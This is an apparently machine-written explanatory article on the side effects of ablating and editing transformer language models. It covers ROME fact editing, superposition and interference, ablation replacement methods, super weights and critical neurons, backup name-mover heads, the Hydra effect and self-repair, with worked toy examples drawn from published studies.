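# Side effects of editing and ablating neural networks: compensation, interference and the limits of precise modification

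## What it means to ablate or edit part of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers that govern those steps, called weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. Researchers can intervene directly on one part of a trained network to learn what it does or to change the network's behaviour without training it again. In an ablation, they replace the part's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, then observe how the prediction changes. In a model edit, they change chosen weights so that the network gives a different answer from then on, such as a corrected fact. Both interventions have side effects because the parts of a network share one working space and depend on each other's output. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind nearly all large language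 models.

### From prompt to prediction

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", an example from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The expected next word is "Seattle". A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then reads these vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back. For token $i$ at layer $l$:

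$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h$ is the running total, usually called the residual stream, $a$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m$ is what its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, where whatever a layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. A component is anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a whole layer, one attention head or a single neuron.

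Attention heads move information between tokens. A head working at the last token, "downtown", can copy some of the information from the stream at "Needle". Each layer has several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs independently.

An MLP layer works on one token at a time. It has two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function $g$ between them, and it computes $m = W_{out}\,g(W_{in}\,x)$, where $x$ is the stream as the layer reads it. The first matrix determines which neurons become active, and the second turns that pattern into a vector for the stream. Researchers often interpret this as a lookup in which the pattern of activity for "Space Needle" is the key and the vector that the second matrix returns is the value.

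MLP and attention layers seem to play different roles in completing a factual prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes early MLP layers adding attributes to the subject's vector, and later attention layers extracting the one needed to complete the prompt. So the MLP layers would add "Seattle" and many other attributes of the Space Needle at the end of the subject's name, and later heads would copy "Seattle" to the position of "downtown". This division does not hold in every model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) zeroed the attention or the MLP updates at the last subject token, five consecutive layers at a time. They found that in Qwen-based models the early attention layers contributed more to recall than the MLP layers did.

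After the last layer the model normalises the vector at "downtown", which mainly means dividing it by its own overall size, and compares the result with a fixed vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a logit, the score for that token, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the decomposition, which with the normalisation included looks like this:

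$$\text{logit}(\text{Seattle}) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{c} o_c \cdot w_{\text{Seattle}}$$

where $o_c$ is the output of component $c$ at the last token, $w_{\text{Seattle}}$ is the fixed vector for "Seattle" and $\sigma$ is the normalising factor. One catch is that $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream. If a component's output changes, $\sigma$ usually changes as well, and with it the size of everyone else's contribution. The tidy sum holds exactly only while $\sigma$ stays put.

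Some newer designs depart from plain addition. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reviews two of them. Attention Residuals weights the stored outputs of earlier layers according to their content, and Hyper-Connections keeps several residual streams at once. Most ablation and editing experiments use models with plain addition, such as GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama.

### Removing a part and rewriting a fact

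An ablation usually lasts for one run. To find out how much a prediction depends on a component, the experimenter replaces that component's output while the model processes the prompt, then lets the rest of the computation continue. The replacement can be zeros, an average, or the component's output on an unrelated prompt. The weights don't change, so the next run is normal. An edit changes the weights, so it affects every later run.

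Suppose that one middle MLP layer is mainly responsible for supplying "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle. Zeroing the layer's output at the subject's last token lowers the logit for "Seattle" but doesn't supply another city. It also removes whatever else the layer supplied about the Space Needle, and zeroing the layer at every token would remove its contribution for every other subject. To make the model answer "Paris", an editor has to leave the layer running and change what it returns for one key. Rank-one model editing (ROME), the method of Meng and colleagues, is designed to do this by altering one matrix so that the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a new value, while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible.

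In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the first kind of experiment can guide the second, so that finding the layer that holds a fact tells researchers which layer to edit. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and located facts with causal tracing, which restores a part of the network instead of removing one. They added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 in a prompt about the Space Needle. They then copied clean MLP outputs back in, a few layers at a time, to see how much of the probability returned. They did this for 652 facts and compared the results with the success of ROME edits at different layers.

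Tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between them was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. ROME's edits worked at nearly every layer, averaging 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, on a scale where 100% means that the new answer gained all the probability it could.

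An edit can work without changing the place where the old fact is stored, because each layer adds its output to a shared residual stream. The new value only has to reach the later layers and outweigh what is already there. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that anyone has found the old fact, let alone removed it.

### Why features overlap

Both interventions would have fewer side effects if every piece of information had its own place in the network. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about a city", and researchers usually picture each feature as a direction in the space of possible vectors. A space with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but a network can use far more features than that. The residual stream is especially crowded. A single MLP layer typically has four times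 as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per dimension have already written to it.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it makes the features overlap, or interfere. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because two of them are seldom active together and a nonlinear function can filter out the faint false signals.

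Three equally important, equally rare features in two dimensions make the smallest useful example. The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $C = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. To read a feature off a vector, take the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction. Suppose that only $B$ is present, at strength 1, and that someone then intervenes on $A$:

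| Vector | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| After removing everything along A's direction | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| After adding one unit of A instead | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

In the untouched vector the false readings are negative, so a function that sets negative numbers to zero recovers $B$ perfectly. Removing $A$'s direction reduces $B$'s strength by a quarter, even though $A$ was not present. Adding one unit of $A$ instead halves $B$'s strength. Rotating $A$'s direction would not help much, because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. Moving $A$ away from $B$ brings it closer to $C$ or into line with $B$ in the opposite direction.

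Large models have thousands of dimensions, and many directions can be almost perpendicular, so any single overlap may be tiny. The amount of superposition in these models is hard to establish. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that measuring it exactly requires knowing a model's true features, which is possible in toy models but not in real ones. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) extend the idea from activations to weights, which are what an edit changes. They regard the resulting interference as a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole rather than one example at a time.

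### Three kinds of side effect

The most serious unwanted result is damage to unrelated abilities. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, a model might write worse prose or fail at arithmetic. A common check is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

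A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. A jump in perplexity after an edit means the edit has done broad damage.

Related facts cause a different problem, because some should change and others should not. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should also place it in France and stop recommending it to visitors to Seattle, but the locations it gives for other Seattle landmarks should not change. An edit can fail by missing consequences of the new fact or by changing related facts that should have stayed the same.

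Compensation by other components is mostly a problem for ablation. After an ablation, the rest of the network may change its output in a way that makes up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The ablated component then looks less important than it was. Detecting self-repair requires measuring two effects of the same ablation, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines using terms from causal inference. The total effect is the change in the output when the experimenter alters a component and lets everything after it respond. The direct effect is the change when the experimenter alters the component and holds everything else at its value from the intact run.

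Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example in which a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, yet ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The table fills in the other components with invented numbers to show how this can happen:

| Contribution to the logit for "Seattle" | Intact run | Head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 0.5 | 0 |
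| A later head | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A late MLP layer | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Total | 12.0 | 11.8 |

The direct effect of the ablation is −0.5 and the total effect is −0.2. Self-repair is the difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The later head supplies 0.2 of this and the MLP layer supplies 0.1.

The total effect can also be much larger than the direct one. The MLP layer that supplies "Seattle" at the end of "Space Needle" affects the next word only through later components. It has no direct effect because the model computes its prediction from the stream at "downtown", and only attention heads can move information there from earlier positions. A small direct effect therefore doesn't show that a component is unimportant, and neither does a small total effect.

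Self-repair involves no learning, since it happens within a single run with frozen weights. Later components compute the same functions as before, but their outputs differ because the ablation has changed the stream they read. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose output is $x + f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the input and $x$ normally equals $u$. The function $f$ returns 0 when $x = u$ and returns $u$ otherwise. With an input of 5, the intact network outputs 5 + 0. If an experimenter forces $x$ to 0, the network outputs 0 + 5, the same total, even though $f$ has not changed.

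In that toy example, the spare part is inactive until the ablation. In real networks, compensation may not require an inactive part to switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components are already active in the intact model, pushing against the component the experimenter later ablates. The MLP layer in the table behaves this way, lowering the logit for "Seattle" by 0.4 in the intact run and by only 0.3 after the head is ablated.

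## What ablation does beyond removing a component

After an ablation, later components respond to the replacement value as well as to the loss of the original output. Much of the damage that ablation studies measure comes from the replacement value.

### Four replacement values

Write $A(x)$ for a component's output on prompt $x$, $M(x)$ for the intact model's prediction, and $M(x, a)$ for its prediction when the experimenter forces the component's output to be $a$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several choices of $a$, four of which work for any task:

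$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & a = 0\\
\text{mean:}\quad & a = \mathbb{E}_{X'}[A(X')]\\
\text{resample:}\quad & a = A(X')\\
\text{optimal:}\quad & a = \arg\min_{a'}\ \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a'),\, M(X)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

$X$ and $X'$ are prompts drawn independently from a reference set, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over the reference set, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other prompt, picked at random. Li and Janson introduce optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the predictions closest to the originals on average. No formula gives this constant directly, so they start from the mean and adjust it gradually by gradient descent, the method used to train networks.

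A toy case shows how the four methods differ. Suppose one component outputs a number and a later component returns that number, capped at 6. On four equally common prompts, the first component outputs 3, 4, 5 and 8, so the later one returns 3, 4, 5 and 6. Let the loss be the squared distance from the intact result. The table shows the result of each method on the prompt where the first component outputs 8, followed by the average loss over all four prompts.

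| Method | What replaces the 8 | Result (intact: 6) | Average loss, all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 21.5 |
| Resample | 3, 4, 5 or 8 at random | 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Optimal | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.25 |

The mean does better than the optimal constant on this prompt, although the optimal constant is best on average. The mean is slightly too high overall because it counts the 8 in full, while the cap makes an 8 count as a 6.

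Among replacements that don't depend on the current prompt, the optimal constant gives the lowest average loss. A random replacement, such as a resampled value, is a mixture of constants, so its average loss is a weighted average of theirs and can't be lower than that of the best constant.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that ablating a component does damage. The first is deletion, where later components no longer get the information that the ablated component had about the prompt. The second is spoofing, where the replacement value gives later components wrong information.

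Suppose an experimenter resamples the MLP layer that supplies "Seattle" for the Space Needle and draws a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The model loses "Seattle" but also receives "Paris", and may answer "Paris" with some confidence. A replacement can also clash with the other components' outputs. The combination may never have come up in training, and later outputs can become incoherent.

All four methods delete the same information, so any loss above that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing. In the toy case, spoofing accounts for 20.25 of the 21.5 loss under zero ablation.

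Li and Janson measured this effect in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. They ablated heads and MLP layers one at a time. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% under resampling and 33.0% under mean ablation. Spoofing therefore caused about 89%, 82% and 67% of the loss under those three methods. These are minimum figures, because even the best constant may cause a little spoofing.

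The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, so most of the information in it stays correct. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

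Optimal ablation requires researchers to fit a new constant for every component and task, and Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant might activate mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for the task. The method measures how much the model needs the component's information about the prompt. Someone who plans to delete a head outright instead needs to know how sensitive the model is to losing it, which *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) tests with zero ablation. The paper splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. A head that added the same vector on every prompt would therefore look useless under mean ablation, even if the model failed without it.

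### States that no input produces

All the components in a network respond to the same prompt, so their outputs are closely related. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. Changing one neuron but not its neighbours therefore creates a combination of values that practically no prompt would produce, which researchers call an off-distribution state. Resampling doesn't avoid the problem, because the component produced the new value on a different prompt, when its neighbours had different values.

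An off-distribution state can be harmless. In the toy case, changing the 8 to a 7 makes no difference, because the cap turns both into a 6. But training adjusted the later components only for states that occurred, so they may not respond sensibly to others.

Zero ablation is often the most disruptive type of ablation because zero is not a neutral value for most components. The toy component outputs numbers from 3 to 8, so 0 is well outside its range. Models trained with dropout are an exception. Dropout sets random parts of the network to zero during training, so later components learn to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson warn that dropout also encourages the network to spread each computation over many components, which makes any one of them harder to study.

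García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, found that mean and zero ablation gave different results when they tried to reduce GPT-2 small to the components needed for a single task, predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym. Starting at the last layer and working backwards, they ablated each component and removed it permanently if the predictions barely changed. With mean ablation, they removed all but two of the attention heads, a third of the model's size, and kept 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell rapidly towards zero with zero ablation after they removed more than about 20%. They suggest that zeroing a component is more likely to push later components off-distribution.

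The choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter less when an experiment removes many components at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) ablated large groups of components in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to four billion weights, first with zeros and then with means. The accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Both methods thus identified the same groups as damaging, although a correlation can't show that the losses were equally large.

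### How unevenly the damage falls

Early studies of image classifiers found that many parts could be removed with little effect. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers from trained networks. Most deletions barely affected a residual network, whose layers add to a running total as a transformer's do. In an older design without that running total, deleting one layer reduced accuracy to chance. Morcos and colleagues (2018) ablated single units and found that those responding selectively to one class of image were no more important than the others. In language models, Michel and colleagues (2019) zeroed each of the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, across several tasks. Most heads contributed very little, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026).

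Newer models can also lose many heads with little loss of accuracy. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a test on a reasoning model with 1,920 heads. The intact model solved 64.1% of a set of maths problems, and removing 128 heads made no significant difference. Removing 256 heads at random lowered accuracy to 52.7%. Removing 512 at random lowered it to 37%, and removing the 512 that the experimenters believed to be most important for reasoning lowered it to 28%.

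A single head can nevertheless be critical. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, pruned the heads in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B one by one and tested the model on grade-school maths. Most removals reduced accuracy little or not at all, but a few reduced it by about 60 percentage points each. The effects of removing whole layers were just as uneven. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of the first few layers cut accuracy on a simple lookup task by up to 80 points, while removing a later one had little effect.

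Some of this unevenness depends on how researchers score the model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the metric, the replacement value and the reference set as choices that ablation studies often leave implicit. Song and colleagues tested the effect of the metric on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but removing middle and late layers also caused large losses when the model had to write out its answer. A badly damaged model can still rank four fixed options correctly, so a multiple-choice score may not show that it no longer writes sensible text.

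Yu, Wang and colleagues found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to generate text and raise its perplexity by three orders of magnitude. The 7-billion-parameter Llama has one such "super weight". Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, did only slight harm.

According to Apple's account of its researchers' study, the super weight is usually in an early layer, in the second matrix of the MLP. It produces a huge activation that later layers pass along, with the same size and position whatever the prompt. This activation holds down the probability of stopwords, common words such as "the" and "of". Without it, stopwords become much more likely and words that carry meaning become less likely. Because the activation is so constant, mean ablation at that position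 would hardly change it, and one of the most important values in the network would look irrelevant.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on ten models. In five, they zeroed the positions listed by Yu and colleagues, and all five models collapsed. Zeroing the four positions listed for OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test, again a lenient metric, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In the other five models, they zeroed the largest weights and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that not every language model has super weights, but this part of the evidence is weak because Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and had already shown that a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is a super weight.

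One of those five apparently robust models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, broke down in another experiment. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to the input of 21 models, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this took 11 neurons, and perplexity rose from 12 to about 400. Across the 21 models, the number ranged from 3 to 45. In three models with 70 billion weights or more, zeroing between three and seven neurons reduced the scores on all seven benchmarks to zero.

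Testing these neurons one at a time would have missed them. Qin and colleagues found four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and tried every combination:

| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1,590,000 |

Adding up the effects of the four single ablations would predict a perplexity of about 20. Qin and colleagues suggest that the remaining neurons partly compensate until the last one is ablated.

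Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many specialised subnetworks, may be less fragile. Wesel (2025) looked for super weights in four of them and reported the results in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on the company Ceramic's website. All four had activation spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when Wesel zeroed the weights behind them. Its three super weights were in three experts that earlier research had identified as critical. Wesel attributes the difference to the other models spreading tokens more evenly during training, so that no single weight becomes indispensable. Nobody has tested this by training models that differ only in how evenly they spread tokens, and with only four models the pattern could be a coincidence.

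### Components with several jobs

Ablating a component that serves several tasks removes its contribution to all of them. To measure how often this happens, Li and Subramani identified circuits for six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic and science questions. A circuit is the set of components that a model relies on for a task. They estimated how much each attention head and MLP layer contributed to the right answer, and included a component in a task's circuit if it ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the task's prompts. Then they zeroed each circuit and tested the model on all six tasks.

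Removing another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of estimating contributions and 5.4 with another. For most tasks, removing equally many random components of the same types did less harm, so the circuits did matter, but for nearly every task rather than only their own.

Part of the explanation is that the circuits consisted largely of MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP layers, so a circuit made up of a tenth of the components has about 23 members. With the first method, over 93% of a circuit's members were MLP layers. Ablating any circuit in Gemma 2 2B therefore removed most of the model's MLP layers, which would probably ruin performance on any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers.

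To look for more specialised parts, Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception. Removing the components exclusive to addition cut the model's accuracy at addition by 95% and its accuracy on the other five tasks by 25%.

Li and Subramani separated tasks more cleanly when they built circuits from individual MLP neurons rather than larger components. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its performance by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's circuit. But the neurons that mattered varied from prompt to prompt. With the first method, the shared circuit covered a median of only 4% of the neurons that mattered on a given prompt, compared with 89% for circuits of heads and MLP layers. A set of neurons specific to one task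 may therefore describe only a small part of how the model does that task.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, got more encouraging results with attention heads. They zeroed random sets of heads in Llama and Qwen models, measured accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate how much each head mattered for skills such as maths and coding. Removing the top five heads for a skill lowered performance on it by up to 60% and largely spared unrelated tasks. The two studies don't conflict, because Bair and colleagues removed only a handful of heads and no MLP layers. But their regression assumes that the effects of separate ablations roughly add up, which was badly wrong for the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

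Bair and colleagues also found "universal" heads, whose removal severely damaged many skills at once. Removing heads can also improve performance. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) searches for small sets, typically of three heads, whose removal makes a model better at a task. Such sets could exist if a head that helps with one task interferes with another.

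## How the rest of a network compensates for a removed part

In 2022, researchers ablated the three attention heads that seemed to produce the answer in a simple language task, but the model still answered almost as well because other heads made up for the loss. Later experiments found compensation in larger models and on ordinary text. The amount of compensation varies greatly between components, and even between tokens for the same component.

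### The name-mover heads and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification, the name-completion task from Li and Janson's experiment. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct name is "Mary", which occurs only once. They measured the model's margin, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences the margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

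Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that accounts for most of the model's performance on this task. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the last token, which makes later heads attend less to "John". Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name-mover heads, then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. To check the copying, the researchers fed name tokens to each name-mover head and looked at which tokens its output favoured. The input name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

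Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-movers by replacing the heads' outputs with averages from similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%, although the ablation should have disabled the circuit's last step. When they searched again for heads that directly affected the prediction, they found new ones and labelled the top eight "backup name-mover heads". Four of these had already behaved much like name-movers before the ablation. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

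Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment with zero ablation and a single sentence template. The margin fell by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. They also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to it:

| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name-movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
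| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole margin, including non-attention parts | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The ablation directly removed 2.52 from the margin, but the margin fell by only 0.28 overall, so the rest of the network made up 2.24, or 89% of the loss. Gong and colleagues attribute this recovery to the backup heads, whose contribution roughly tripled. By their figures, though, the other 133 heads made up just as much of the loss, because they went from lowering the margin to raising it. Those 133 include two heads that Wang and colleagues had found to work against the correct name in the intact model.

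Ablating the backups along with the name-movers does far more damage than the separate ablations would suggest:

| Heads ablated | Sum of the losses from ablating each head alone | Loss from ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Even without all eleven heads, the model keeps about half its margin.

Backup heads make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete, because a circuit could match the intact model perfectly and still omit every head that takes over after an ablation. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, in which the circuit and the full model must also behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. Their own circuit failed this test, even with the backup heads included. When they searched for the removals that would best expose a difference, the circuit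 and the full model differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original margin.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, to test whether the backups were specific to one small model and one narrow task. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated whole attention or MLP layers one at a time, replacing the layer's output at the last token with outputs from 15 other prompts.

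McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to reduce the predicted token's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since the ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the reduction was smaller. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the predicted token's logit. The remaining attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers, which had been lowering that logit, lowered it less. The researchers named the compensation by another attention layer the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

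To measure the whole response, they added up the changes in every later layer's direct effect:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{l\,\in\,\text{later layers}} \big(\text{DE}_{\text{ablated}}(l) - \text{DE}_{\text{intact}}(l)\big)$$

When a middle layer was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of its direct contribution to the logit. For example, if the layer had directly contributed 1, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

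The compensation was most predictable after ablations of attention layer 23, out of 32, where the layer's direct effect on a prompt explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. This figure measures how regular the compensation was, not how complete. It is also not good evidence of backup heads, because almost all of the response came from MLP layers reducing their opposing effect. Attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier. The earliest layers hardly affect the output directly, so comparing direct effects can't reveal much about them.

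Dropout isn't necessary for compensation. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to compensate because training with dropout rewards having backup components, but Chinchilla, the model McGrath and colleagues studied, was trained without dropout and compensated anyway. Dropout could still strengthen compensation in models that use it.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads instead of whole layers, and used general text instead of selected prompts. They calculated self-repair as in the earlier Space Needle example, subtracting the change in the head's direct effect from the change in the correct token's logit. If the result is negative for a helpful head, later components made the damage worse, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

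The main experiment in "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" replaced the output of each attention head in Pythia-1B, one head at a time, with its output on different text. It used a million tokens from the Pile, the model's training data. Because a typical head matters on only a few tokens, the paper also averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, as did heads in models of other sizes and families. Self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no later heads or MLP layers to compensate for them, because the final normalisation step also contributes.

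The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. The network might barely compensate for a head on one token and overcompensate on another, where the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of ablating the head there. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as late heads being 70% repaired, fits the data. The regular pattern that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23 came from one kind of prompt and from ablating a whole layer, so it may not extend to single heads on ordinary text.

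Researchers can usually still find circuits despite partial repair, because a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, and an important one still stands out if its measured effect shrinks by half. They are more likely to miss borderline components, or components used in narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete. Rushing and Nanda also informally observe that the network doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that help it continue a repeated sequence.

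Their definition covers only a head's direct effect. The MLP layer that supplies "Seattle" has no direct effect, so if a later layer replaced some of the missing information, the calculation would count any remaining loss as breakage and would not measure the repair.

The name "backup head" is also misleading. When Rushing and Nanda ran GPT-2 small on more general text, some of the supposed backups moved names with nothing ablated. These heads seem to have a regular function that the name-movers happen to perform first in sentences about Mary and John.

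Compensation can grow as more heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the prompt, one by one from Pythia-410M. As the remaining retrieval heads contributed less, the backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copying almost stopped doing so. When the researchers instead removed only what the retrieval heads fed directly into the backup heads, the backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. Their response to full ablation must therefore depend on more than the loss of that direct input.

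### Finding backups by ablating twice

An ordinary ablation study cannot detect a backup that has no effect until another component fails. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let $q$ be 1 when the main heads work and 0 when they don't, and let $b$ be the output of a backup, normally 1. The network's answer depends on $q + (1-q)b$. A third component, $n$, also outputs 1 but never affects the answer.

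| | Main heads working | Main heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else ablated | 1 | 1 |
| Backup $b$ also ablated | 1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant component $n$ also ablated | 1 | 1 |

In the intact network, ablating $b$ changes nothing, just like ablating $n$. Gradient-based scores, which estimate the effect of a small change, can't distinguish the two either, because the gradient with respect to $b$, $1-q$, is also zero. The difference appears only after the main heads are removed.

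Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, makes this comparison for every candidate head. The researcher has to supply the set of main heads, $S$. For a candidate $u$, the procedure is:

1. Ablate $u$ alone and record how much the model's logits change.
2. Ablate all of $S$ together and record the new logits.
3. Ablate $S$ and $u$ together, and record how much the logits change from step 2.
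4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

With $z$ for the logits and a subscript for whatever is ablated ($z_0$ being the intact model), the score is

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_{\{u\}})$$

A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. To measure the size of a change $v$, Gong and colleagues use

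$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

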